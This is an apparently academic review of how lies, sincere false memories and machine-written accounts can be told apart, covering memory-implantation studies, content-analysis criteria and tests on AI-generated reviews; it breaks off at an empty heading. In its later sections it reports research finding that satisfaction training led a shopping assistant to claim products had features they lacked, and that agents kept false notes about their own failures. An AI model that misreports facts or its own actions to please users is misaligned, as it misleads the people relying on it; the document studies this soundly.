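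## Telling a lie from a sincere false memory

Sincere false memories are a problem for any method that scores content, because content criteria are meant to distinguish remembering from inventing. If a woman's flatmate borrows her bicycle and the police ask her many questions about a thief, she may come to remember one in a green jacket. She is not lying when she tells them about him. She has a memory, although she is wrong about where it came from, and she describes it as any witness would. She may tell events out of order, recall the man's words or correct herself.

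She also is not trying to deceive anyone, so she has no reason to hide doubts or gaps in her memory, or to leave out facts that someone could check. She might readily name the librarian on duty because she expects him to confirm her story. Her account can therefore meet both the criteria that are supposed to reflect memory and those that are supposed to reflect honest self-presentation.

This argument holds only if a false memory contains enough detail to describe. According to reality monitoring (RM) theory, a false memory should contain less sensory and contextual detail than a real one. But Pezdek, Finger and Hodge argued in 1997 that people build false memories partly from their knowledge of similar events, which could make those memories rich and convincing. Experiments are needed to determine which prediction is right.

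### Wrong details, wrong attributions and events that never happened

A sincere account can be wrong in several ways, which leave different amounts of real memory in it.

| Error | Example | What comes from experience | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail of a real event | She saw the thief, but his jacket was grey | Almost everything | Camera footage |
| Real event, wrong person or time | She saw a theft outside the library last year and now remembers it as Tuesday's | The whole scene, but not its date | Last year's police report |
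| Wholly false event | Nobody stole the bicycle | The library, the street and the bicycle | The flatmate, or the bicycle itself |

Blaming the wrong person for a real crime can lead to a wrongful conviction. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Gregory Kelly, whom a court convicted in 2014 of sexually assaulting a four-year-old boy. The boy had accused him after several leading interviews, and his testimony was the only evidence linking Kelly to the crime. According to the paper, the conviction was overturned in 2019 after someone else confessed. If that confession was true, the boy had accused the wrong person of a real crime. The case does not show whether he came to remember Kelly as his attacker or only agreed with the interviewers.

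Most experiments on false memories of whole events concern events that never happened, so their results may not apply to the other two errors.

### How researchers plant a false memory

In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a booklet with four stories from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of the stories. The researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and cried until an elderly woman helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews. Six participants (25 per cent) reported a memory of getting lost.

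In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland. They excluded another 63 because a relative thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre. The interviewers encouraged people who remembered nothing to keep thinking and to imagine how the event might have gone. Coders found at least a partial memory of the false event in 15 per cent of participants at the booklet stage, 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent in the second.

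Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, describe one explanation of how false memories form. A person accepts that the event could have happened, forms an image or story of it, and then mistakes that for a memory. Experiments in Brewin and Andrews's review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, fit this account. When researchers asked people to imagine spilling a punchbowl at a wedding, 36 per cent reported some memory of it, compared with 12 per cent of those who only thought about it. Plausibility seems to matter too. In another study, three of 20 people reported a memory of getting lost in a mall, but none remembered receiving an enema.

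One of the Irish participants told the interviewer that they had remembered nothing the last time. They now described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. They found it "weird" that they remembered the skirt. The researchers' sample story includes an elderly lady but does not describe her clothes. In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a coder could count the skirt as a superfluous detail and the participant's surprise as a doubt about their own testimony, both of which CBCA treats as signs of truthfulness.

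### Remembering an event and believing that it happened

Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants whether they remembered getting lost. Their answers did not match the coders' judgements well (kappa = 0.46).

| Judged by | Result after the second interview | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | Remembered the event substantially | 8% |
| Coders | Remembered part of it | 27% |
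| Participants | Remembered it | 14% |
| Participants | Did not remember it but believed it had happened | 52% |

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the 43 transcripts in which coders had found a false memory, looking for six details of the planted story, such as crying or the elderly woman. Drouin and colleagues report that people with supposedly full memories explicitly recalled an average of 2.7 of the six details, and that a fifth of them did not explicitly recall being lost. About half of the 43 described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories could be as low as 4 per cent.

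Murphy and Ciara Greene replied that some of the six details were badly chosen. One was the participant's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned. In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Kimberley Wade, Loftus and others argue that real memories also contain errors and omissions, so a false memory need not reproduce the planted story. They also think the exact rate matters less than the fact that false memories occur.

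Other experiments depend less on whether a relative remembers correctly. Wade and colleagues showed 20 people a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, and after three interviews half reported at least a partial memory of the ride. Bücken and colleagues asked 294 people which events on a list had happened to them in childhood. They later told each participant that he or she had confirmed five events, including one the participant had denied. At that point, 3.4 per cent reported a memory of the denied event, and another 15 per cent believed it had happened but did not remember it.

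These rates come from volunteers and mostly harmless events, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how likely a particular witness is to have a false memory. Critics of the mall study also doubt that getting lost can be compared with abuse. The difference between memory and belief still matters in a real case. Someone who has only accepted a suggestion may accuse another person in good faith, but has little to describe and will probably score low. Someone with a false memory can describe more of the details that the criteria cover.

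### Scoring accounts of suggested events

*The Nature of Real, Implanted, and Fabricated Memories for Emotional Childhood Events* (Porter, Yuille and Lehman, 1999) compared all three kinds of account. In three interviews that included guided imagery, 77 students discussed stressful childhood events, such as a serious animal attack. Twenty-six per cent came to report a complete memory of a false event, and another 30 per cent a partial one. Judges scored the accounts on a mixture of criteria, including a few from CBCA.

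Later summaries of the results differ. Drouin and colleagues report that the implanted memories contained fewer details than the real ones. Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, report that the implanted memories contained as many details as the real ones but were less coherent.

Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues tested CBCA more fully. Their first experiment used transcripts from an earlier study in which researchers had persuaded people that they once put Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk and got into trouble for it. Each of the 28 participants also described a real event from school. In the second experiment, students carried out odd tasks, such as sticking pins in a small scarecrow. A week later they described one task they had done, one they had not done but the interviewer insisted was on video, and one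 the interviewer asked them to pretend they had done.

The same two judges, who had used CBCA in real cases, scored each of 16 criteria from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 32. The table gives average totals. Those in the last row are sums of the published averages for each criterion.

| Experiment and type of false memory | People | True event | Suggested event | Invented event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
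| School prank, partial | 7 | 12.5 | 7.9 | – |
| School prank, full | 21 | 13.6 | 12.8 | – |
| Recent task, partial | 32 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Recent task, full | 19 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.3 |

Overall, accounts of true events scored higher on CBCA than accounts of suggested ones. Among people with partial memories of a task, the difference was substantial (equivalent to a d of about 0.93). For full memories, neither experiment found a significant difference. The published effect size for full memories of the prank converts to a d of 0.16, or an AUC of about 0.55. With about 20 people in each full-memory group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference, so they do not show that CBCA is useless for detecting full false memories.

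Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suggest that fuller false memories contain more perceptual detail and so meet more criteria. The prank experiment fits this explanation, since accounts of the suggested event scored much higher when the false memory was full than when it was partial, although only seven people had partial memories. The second experiment fits it less well, because accounts of the suggested event scored about the same for full and partial memories. The gap between real and suggested events narrowed because people with full false memories gave poorer accounts of the task they had really done.

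The self-presentation criteria, which are meant to indicate truth, were met more often in false memories. In both experiments, people admitted gaps in their memory more often when describing the suggested event than when describing the true one. Leaving the criteria for corrections, admitted gaps and doubts out of the score would increase the difference for full memories of the prank from 0.8 to 1.2 points. A person with a false memory may not want to hide such weaknesses.

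Admitted gaps in memory might therefore help to distinguish a false memory from a lie. In the second experiment, scores for admitting gaps averaged 1.72 out of 2 for partial false memories and 1.55 for full ones, but only 0.86 and 0.95, respectively, for the same people's invented accounts. However, the interviewer pressed anyone who could not remember the suggested task, which invites such admissions, and simply asked people to make up the other one. The pattern also may not hold for an accuser who has told the story many times. The total score would not help, because the invented accounts scored slightly higher than the false memories.

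Erdmann, Volbert and Böhm (2004) studied children, for whom the question matters most in practice. They suggested false events to first graders over several interviews. According to Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, six CBCA criteria separated true from suggested accounts in the first interview, but only four did in the fifth. According to the 2004 paper's title, children report suggested events "even when interviewed in a non-suggestive manner." A careful interview by an expert may therefore come too late to remove the effect of earlier questions.

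### Whether the remaining difference helps with one witness

There is good evidence that true memories are richer on average than false ones. The Irish participants coded as having a false memory rated the clarity of their true memories at 6.1 out of 10 and that of the false one at 3.2. True memories also involved more sound and feeling. In the booklets, the 18 people who already reported a false memory wrote an average of 83 words about each true event and 44 about the false event of getting lost.

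Some of this difference may come from the choice of true events. Murphy and colleagues had asked relatives to avoid favourite family stories, but the family often discussed many of the events used. In the prank experiment, the true event was about two years more recent than the false one. An accuser's account of a real event that was brief, old or confusing could be less detailed than someone else's false memory.

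The difference also depends on which false memories reach a court. Most of those in the Irish study were partial, and people's willingness to testify about them averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. People are less likely to report a crime they remember only vaguely, so assessors will probably see the fuller false memories more often. Even the RM features may be weak for these. People with full false memories of a task rated their sensory experience at 2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for the task they had done, although the real memory was clearer to them.

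If the CBCA scores of true and suggested accounts differ by a d of 0.16, about 53 per cent of true accounts and 47 per cent of suggested ones will score above the midpoint between the two averages. If the probability that the event happened was 50 per cent beforehand, a score above the midpoint would raise it to 53 per cent. At the d of 0.93 found for partial memories of a task, the same result would raise it to 68 per cent, but the assessor would first have to know that any false memory was only partial.

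Comparing a witness's account with her other memories might work better. When Murphy and colleagues revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85 per cent of all participants identified it. But most of them had never reported remembering the false story, and they knew that exactly one was false, which a witness in court would not know about her own memories.

Other people do not readily notice the difference. Murphy and colleagues showed interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors without warning them that an event might be false. The jurors judged that the event had really happened 70 per cent of the time when the participant claimed to remember getting lost, and 58 per cent of the time when the participant neither remembered nor believed it, so their trust did not come mainly from the richness of the memory. In *Do False Memories Look Real?* (2020), Shaw showed 124 people videos of someone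 describing a true and a false memory. The viewers classified 61 per cent of the false memories correctly, which Shaw reports as no better than chance.

### Reconstructing how the statement arose

The words of an account may not reveal a false memory, so assessors depend on the step in statement validity assessment (SVA) that traces the account's history. They need to know exactly what people asked the witness, what the witness had already heard or read when questioned, and which details each version added. Messages and recordings are the best sources, since a worried parent, for example, may not remember how she worded a question.

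For the bicycle, the history might look like this:

| Day | What prompted her | What she said |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Nothing; she texts a friend | "Came out and my bike's gone" |
| Wednesday | Her mother asks, "Didn't you see anyone near it?" | "There was a man by the railings, I think" |
| Friday | A neighbour mentions a thief in a green jacket | "That could have been him" |
| Monday | An officer asks, "How did he cut the lock?" | "With big cutters. He said, 'It's my brother's'" |

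The man, the jacket and the cutting of the lock each appear only after someone else has brought up the idea. The first message is stronger evidence, because someone who had watched a man ride off on her bicycle would be unlikely to write that she came out and found it gone. An assessor who saw only Monday's transcript would miss this conflict.

New details alone prove little, because people also recall more true events with repeated questioning. In the Irish study, participants remembered 75 per cent of the true events in the booklet and 87 per cent by the second interview. The assessor has to ask where the new details came from. Nobody suggested the remark about the brother, which favours her account, but nobody seems to have suggested the navy skirt either.

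A history of suggestive questioning doesn't show that the event never happened. Parents may ask leading questions because a child has really been abused, and the child's later account may mix memory with suggestion. However, *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* describes an Italian case in which the court ruled that a psychotherapist had implanted false memories of sexual abuse in a young girl.

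### Reversing a false memory

Some false memories can be reversed without first knowing which memories are false. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) interviewed people three times about plausible childhood events that had not happened, such as running away or a car accident. By the third interview, 27 per cent had formed a false memory under mild suggestion and 56 per cent under strong suggestion.

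In the fourth session, the researchers explained that a memory can come from an outside source, such as another person's story, and interviewed participants again. In the fifth, they explained that people can develop false memories. The rates then fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, the same as after the first interview. The explanations affected true memories less. A year later, when participants had long known the truth about the study, 5 per cent still had a false memory.

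An interviewer could use both instructions in a real case, because neither requires her to know what happened. She would learn most by asking the witness where each part of the memory comes from, and the answers might lead to a photograph or conversation that an investigator could trace. But the instructions would not settle whether the event happened. A quarter of the people in the strong-suggestion group still reported the false event after both instructions, so a witness who stands by her account may be wrong. The instructions might also lead a witness to withdraw a real memory. Bücken and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a warning about misinformation made people who had not been misled answer fewer questions correctly.

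The method also failed in a different setting, where Bücken and colleagues trained about half of their participants to think about the sources of their memories before a third session. Afterwards, 5.1 per cent of the trained group and 2.9 per cent of the others reported a false memory, and 20 and 22 per cent, respectively, reported a false belief. These participants thought they had confirmed the event themselves earlier, so a lesson about outside influence may have given them little reason to doubt it. A witness who has repeated her story for months may be in a similar position, because she can remember telling it.

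An interviewer who tries either instruction should record the witness's own account first. Otherwise, a later assessor cannot tell which doubts the witness already had and which came from the instruction.

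## Which cues need an author who experienced something

A language model that writes about a hotel stay has never stayed in a hotel and, unlike a witness with a sincere false memory, has no memory of a stay to describe. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for positive reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. One review they quote mentions a comfortable bed and continues, "I slept like a baby every night."

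The case against treating richness as a sign of experience in such text has four steps:

1. A memory-based cue, such as sensory detail, is informative because people produce experience-based and invented accounts by different processes, which leave different amounts of the cue.
2. A language model asked about a trip or a meal it never had predicts likely text from the request, whether or not the result matches the facts.
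3. The amount of detail in its accounts therefore does not depend on anyone having experienced the event.
4. So an assessor cannot use richness to tell which accounts rest on experience.

Step 2 depends on what information the model receives. A model uses the same kind of calculation to summarise a diary as to invent an account of a dinner, but the diary supplies information about real events. The argument holds only when the request contains no such information.

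Suppose 60 per cent of people's true hotel reviews and 40 per cent of their invented ones contain at least ten sensory details. Finding that many then multiplies the odds that the writer stayed at the hotel by 1.5. Now suppose that guests and people who never stayed there all ask a model for a vivid review, giving it only the hotel's name. If 95 per cent of the reviews in each group contain at least ten sensory details, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and finding them does not change the odds.

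### How far the argument reaches

The argument does not show that a machine-written account is false. A model's training text may describe a famous hotel many times and a small guesthouse hardly at all, so its review of the hotel could be more detailed and more accurate than its review of the guesthouse. The detail would then indicate how much people have written about the hotel, but not whether anyone stayed there.

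The argument also doesn't cover an account that a person supplied and a model rewrote. Suppose a diner notes that she had sea bass, that the waiter dropped a tray and that she left at ten, and asks a model to turn these notes into 200 words. If the finished text mentions a smell of lemon, that detail comes from the model, though the dropped tray may come from her memory. If true notes contain 8 details on average and invented ones 5, with a standard deviation of 3, the effect size is 1.0. If the model then adds 20 details on average, with a standard deviation of 4, regardless of whether the notes are true, the difference between the averages is still 3 but the standard deviation rises to 5. The effect size falls to 0.6 and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.66. An assessor who can get the notes should therefore score them instead of the finished text.

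The argument also doesn't settle whether readers or programs can distinguish machine-written accounts from human ones. Even if they can, they would learn only whether a person or a model wrote the account, not whether it is true, because a person can have a model write up a real dinner or can invent one without help.

### Five cues and the conditions they depend on

The table considers a model that writes about an event from a bare request.

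| Cue | Cause in people | Condition for it to stay informative | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | Perceiving an event leaves more sights and sounds in memory than imagining it | The author perceived some of the events and not others | No. It perceived none of them and can add sights and sounds to any account |
| Unusual detail | Real events depart from general knowledge, which is what most liars work from | The author finds odd details easier to remember than to invent | No. It has nothing to remember and can borrow oddities from other people's stories |
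| Admitted forgetting | Honest witnesses notice gaps in their memory, and liars avoid mentioning any | The author has a memory with gaps, and liars want to hide theirs | No. There is no memory of the event to have gaps |
| Self-correction | Honest witnesses compare what they have just said with what they remember, and liars fear looking unsure | The author has a memory to compare the words with, and liars avoid corrections | No for the event itself, though a model can correct a slip in arithmetic |
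| Checkable detail | Liars leave out what could expose them | The author wants people to believe the account and expects a check | Uncertain. The condition requires no memory, but it does require something like an aim |

When a person writes that she can't remember the waiter's name, she implies that there was a waiter and that she may once have heard his name. The same sentence in a model's account of an imaginary dinner refers to nobody. A rater using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) would credit both sentences equally.

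A model may also leave out a cue. If its accounts contain few corrections, this may be because edited prose contains few, so an assessor should not read their absence as a sign of a liar being cautious.

### Models learn from human text

Models might still reproduce the difference between true accounts and lies, because they learned from human writing. Giorgi and colleagues describe models as mirroring examples that were most likely written by humans. If human lies contain less sensory detail than true accounts, a model could learn both patterns and include less of that detail when the request calls for a lie.

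The cue would then depend on the request. A model might write more vividly when asked for an honest review than when asked for a fake, although it has not stayed at the hotel in either case, and anyone who wanted a convincing fake could ask for an honest review. Training text also seldom comes with reliable labels showing which accounts are lies. A model that imitated people faithfully would reproduce only the modest difference in reality monitoring (RM) scores that researchers find between people's true and false accounts. It could exaggerate that difference if it had learned a stereotype of how liars write.

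Giorgi and colleagues compared 400 reviews by ChatGPT with 400 genuine reviews and 400 that people had invented. They used programs to estimate 13 traits of the writers, such as age and empathy, and on 11 of them ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the invented ones. This similarity may come from the shared task rather than from a deceptive style, because the people who invented reviews had answered the same prompts as ChatGPT, while the genuine reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor.

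The differences in human text may also be too inconsistent for a model to learn. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, had people argue for statements and report whether they believed them. They counted an argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Common linguistic cues were almost unrelated to deception in all three of their collections. In other collections, some cues were weakly related to deception, but the cues differed between collections. These results have limited bearing on sensory detail, because people who argue for a statement have no event to remember.

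### Liars' strategies do not require a memory

The argument from experience does not apply to a cue that depends only on strategy. A burglar leaves the shopkeeper out of his alibi because he fears someone will check it. A model could leave out checkable details in the same way if something made it favour convincing text over accurate text, and if the prospect of a check changed what it wrote.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of answers, can produce something like the first of these. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined two small models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Each model acted as a shopping assistant and received information about a product feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8b, claimed the product had the feature.

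| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training made the assistant much more likely to tell customers what they wanted to hear, but this is not evidence that it avoided claims that could expose a lie. The features included 5G support, which a customer can check after buying the phone. A liar following the strategy behind the verifiability approach (VA) would have been vaguer. Training on ratings may even reward the opposite strategy, if people rate answers with confident, specific claims more highly.

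Researchers could test the second condition directly by giving a model facts about an event and asking for some accounts that follow the facts and others that contradict them. They would request both kinds with and without a warning that an investigator will check the account. If the warning reduced the number of checkable details only in the false accounts, the cue would have a similar basis in that model and in people. If the warning made no difference, a low count would not be evidence that the model was avoiding checkable details.

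### An agent has a record of what it did

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking service, and receives the results as text. If an agent reports that it booked a table for eight o'clock, there is an event to compare the report with, because the booking service either accepted the request or returned an error. The agent has no sensory memory of the event, but the record may still be in its context, which is the text the model can use when it writes.

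Step 2 of the argument therefore does not hold for such reports. A report that draws on the record has a different origin from one that does not, so the two might differ in content. Whether they do depends partly on how well the model can distinguish what it received from what it wrote.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish words they received from words they supplied. A model either received two related words and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to supply a second. It then had to state whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and how confident it was. When the question came with the task or a few turns later, all six models correctly identified every word they had supplied. For words they had received, accuracy ranged from 100 per cent to about chance, largely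 because some models had failed to repeat the word.

In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about them. Average accuracy was 66 per cent for words they had received and 48 per cent for words they had supplied. Without feedback on their answers, most models could hardly distinguish the two sources and tended to answer that they had received the word, although Llama 3.3 did much better. A model's stated confidence did not predict whether its answer was right once other factors were taken into account. An agent's assurance that it remembers doing something is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested whether that model's confidence predicts its accuracy.

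The earlier words were part of the same conversation, so the models should have been able to refer back to them. However, Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default context length, which may have been too short to hold all of the longer conversations. They used small or older openly available models, and newer ones may do better.

Some agents also write notes for their own later use, and those notes can be wrong. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied an agent that attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation and wrote a note after each failure about what had gone wrong. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from these tasks named the correct object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although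 the simulation restated the task at every attempt.

This resembles a sincere false memory, because the agent kept acting on a false stored account. Deleting the notes let it complete two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt. With the notes, those two tasks had taken seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 even without notes, so the false notes were not its only problem. Dixit and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for the original runs. When they repeated the tasks with the newer GPT-4o-mini, its notes always named the correct object.

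The agent's report could match its notes exactly and still be false, so it is more useful to compare the report with the software's log of each action and result.

### An internal sign that a claim is false

A model may carry information about whether a claim is true even when it writes the opposite. Liang and colleagues estimate this by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the claim and recording the probability it assigns to "true." They call this probability p the model's internal belief. They then compare it with y, which is 1 if the model claims elsewhere that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to truth:

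Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims. The table works this out for four statements.

| | Statement 1 (p = 0.9) | Statement 2 (p = 0.8) | Statement 3 (p = 0.2) | Statement 4 (p = 0.1) | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims match the probabilities | True | True | False | False | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Claims reverse them | False | False | True | True | −0.99 | 0.01 |
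| Claims ignore them | True | False | False | True | 0 | 1 |

A liar scores low on the index because reversing the truth requires keeping track of it. An honest mistake also scores low, since the claim matches the probability the model assigned, even though that probability is wrong. The index is undefined for a model that calls every statement true, because a correlation can't be calculated when the answers never vary, although such a model might be the most indifferent to the truth.

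In the shopping experiment, the model made more false claims after training, but its internal probabilities did not worsen to the same degree. Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. If so, a model can make a false claim while still having an internal sign that the claim is false.

The index does not show that this sign affects the wording, which is all an assessor usually sees. False claims might contain more hedges, for example, but researchers would have to test this by comparing the wording of claims that match the model's internal probabilities with the wording of claims that do not. Even then, the sign would help little in judging experience. A model might represent the fact that it has never slept in a hotel, but this is true of every hotel review it writes, so the sign could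 not distinguish one review from another. It might help with factual claims, such as whether the hotel has a pool.

### False, dishonest or neither

David Markowitz, Jeffrey Hancock and Jeremy Bailenson used the phrase "inherently false" in the title of a 2023 paper on hotel reviews (listed on the Stanford Social Media Lab's page for the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*). Giorgi and colleagues, including Markowitz, argue for a similar term, "inherently deceptive." They argue that a model cannot have a human experience but can write as though it had, so its review misleads readers about the author. They contrast this with the intentional deception of a person who invents a stay.

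The phrase is accurate about the review's claim to experience if "I" means the model, but it is too broad for the rest of the text, since the hotel may have spacious rooms. Its accuracy also depends on who presents the review. "I slept like a baby" becomes true if a guest who slept well publishes it under her own name, but someone who publishes it without having stayed there is lying. The same sentence in a novel would not deceive anyone.

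A false account is also not necessarily dishonest. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) treats plausible machine falsehoods as a separate form of misinformation because the systems produce them without the intent that researchers usually look for in people. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts an incorrect answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, and separates lies from false claims that a model copies from its training text. Velutharambath and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between a claim and the author's belief. Under either definition, calling a machine-written review deceptive requires evidence about what the model represents as true, which the review alone does not provide.

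*AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A shopping assistant trained to please customers could meet this definition whether or not it has beliefs. A single review written on request probably would not, because one text does not show a systematic pattern. The definition is useful for preventing harm, but it does not help an assessor determine whether the author believed the account.

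The table compares a model's unintended falsehood with the human kinds.

| Human falsehood | What the person believes | What the person wants | Comparison with a model's unintended falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The account is false | Others to believe it | The model's falsehood lacks the intent, by definition |
| Sincere false memory | The account is true | To report what happened | Also unintended, but the model has no memory of the event. An agent's false note is closer |
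| Confabulation | The account is true | To answer or explain, without deceiving | Similar result: plausible material takes the place of missing information |
| Indifference to truth | May have no view on whether it is true | To make an impression | Similar if training rewarded the impression, though it is disputed whether a model can be indifferent |

Confabulation is a psychiatric term for false memories that a patient reports without trying to deceive anyone. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes an argument for using this term instead of "hallucination," the usual word for a model's false output, because hallucinating implies perceiving. *Confabulation* (2024) cites research in which healthy people, too, often invented story details without meaning to deceive. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) quotes an older description of confabulation as "honest lying"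 and suggests that models may "honestly believe" in a section of the prompt that does not exist. Its evidence is that the models responded as if the section were there, but a model simply following instructions would do the same.

The comparison works best for a question of fact that the model cannot answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) restricts the term to answers that stay wrong however researchers ask the question, probably because the model lacks the relevant information or cannot reach it. If the model has the information and still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. A wrong opening date for a hotel could be either. An invented breakfast is harder to describe as confabulation, because most chatbots can say that they do not eat if someone asks directly. If the user requested a story about a breakfast, the invention is not an error.

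Indifference to truth seems to fit better than lying, because a liar has to care what is true in order to hide it. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that a speaker who is indifferent to truth may not deceive us about the facts, or even intend to, but must deceive us about what he is up to. The post introduces a paper in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* describes the objection that this is a category error, because only something capable of knowing and believing can be indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) in effect removes the need for such a speaker by defining bullshit as a way of producing claims that rewards them for being convincing, regardless of accuracy.

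This last version can be tested, and the results suggest that indifference is a matter of degree. Before Liang and colleagues trained their models to satisfy users, the models' claims about products were strongly associated with the information they had received (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.58). After the training, the association was weaker (0.27), but the claims still followed the facts to some extent. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes hallucinated outputs as looking like assertions but having no connection to the truth. That description would be too strong if applied to everything a model writes.

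## What tests on machine-written accounts have found

Researchers have tested content cues on three kinds of text that involve a language model. Each kind allows a different comparison, so a cue that separates the groups in one test may not help judge truthfulness in another.

| Text | Usual comparison | What a difference in the cues would show |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the whole account | Machine-written and human-written accounts | Whether a person or a model wrote the account |
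| A model writes some accounts under an instruction to be truthful and others under an instruction to deceive | Accounts under the two instructions | Whether the instruction changes the cues |
| A person writes an account and a model rewords it | The account before and after rewording | Which cues the model adds or removes |

In the tests described here, only the reworded accounts could rest on anyone's experience of the event.

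### Reviews written wholly by a model

Two studies from 2023 examined hotel reviews that ChatGPT had written from a bare request. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared ChatGPT with people on 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines, measuring emotion, analytic style, adjectives and readability. According to Giorgi and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT's text was more positive and analytic, used more adjectives and was harder to read. They also call its reviews less descriptive than those people had invented, which is hard to reconcile with the extra adjectives.

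In earlier research, liars often used more negative emotion words than truth tellers, but ChatGPT's made-up hotel reviews were especially positive. ChatGPT had been asked for positive reviews, however, so this doesn't show how a model would invent a bad experience.

Giorgi and colleagues used the same collection of human reviews, so the two studies are not independent. They trained programs to tell each pair of groups apart using 13 estimated traits of the writers.

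| Groups compared | Is one group true and the other false? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People's genuine and invented reviews | Yes | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT's reviews and people's invented ones | No, both are false | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT's reviews and people's genuine ones | Yes | 0.97 |

The program did nearly as well when both groups of reviews were false, so its AUC of 0.97 must have come mostly from differences between ChatGPT's writing and people's, rather than between true and false reviews. When people wrote all the reviews, the AUC fell to 0.68. Even that figure may partly reflect the different sources of the two sets of human reviews.

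ChatGPT's reviews also varied less than people's on most traits, although the researchers had chosen settings meant to make its writing more diverse. This may be partly because one model wrote all 400 reviews from one prompt, with only the hotel's name changed. The trait scores are also rough estimates. The empathy scores, for example, correlated at only 0.26 with people's questionnaire answers in the data used to build the measure.

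Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2025), in *MAiDE-up! Multilingual Deception Detection of AI-generated Hotel Reviews*, extended the comparison to ten languages and found differences in vocabulary and grammar between 10,000 real reviews and 10,000 written by a model. Because all the fake reviews were machine-written and all the real ones came from people, these differences cannot show whether a human reviewer stayed at the hotel.

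### When readers cannot tell who wrote a review

People may not notice differences that a program can find. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in the United Kingdom 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews and half came from ChatGPT o1, a later model than the one in the hotel studies. Participants judged whether a person or a model had written each review and were right 50.8 per cent of the time.

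Readers accepted 65.8 per cent of the human reviews as real, and 64.2 per cent of the machine-written ones. A reader's verdict of "real" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.658/0.642, or about 1.02, which leaves the odds that a person wrote the review almost unchanged. More confident readers were not more accurate.

Seven language models did no better, with accuracies from 36 to 50 per cent. ChatGPT o1 classified nearly all of the reviews it had written as human.

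Several things could explain why this result differs from the high AUCs in the hotel study. Giorgi and colleagues trained a program on labelled examples, while these judges had no such training. The real product reviews averaged only 36 words, which gave the judges little text to assess. Meng and colleagues also studied real reviews first and designed their request to match them, so their result shows how convincing machine text can be when the request is carefully designed.

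A comparison of the two sets of reviews on 13 features, including past-tense verbs and first-person pronouns, found no significant differences. With only 25 reviews in each set, it could easily have missed real differences. The machine reviews were almost twice as long on average, at 66 words, and even that difference was not significant. None of the 13 features measured sensory or checkable detail.

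In this study, a review was "real" if a person had written it, whether or not it was honest. Meng and colleagues cite a UK government study's conclusion that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites is probably fake. Some of the 25 human reviews may therefore have been lies, and a judge who suspected one of them for good reason would have lost a point.

### Models told to be truthful or to deceive

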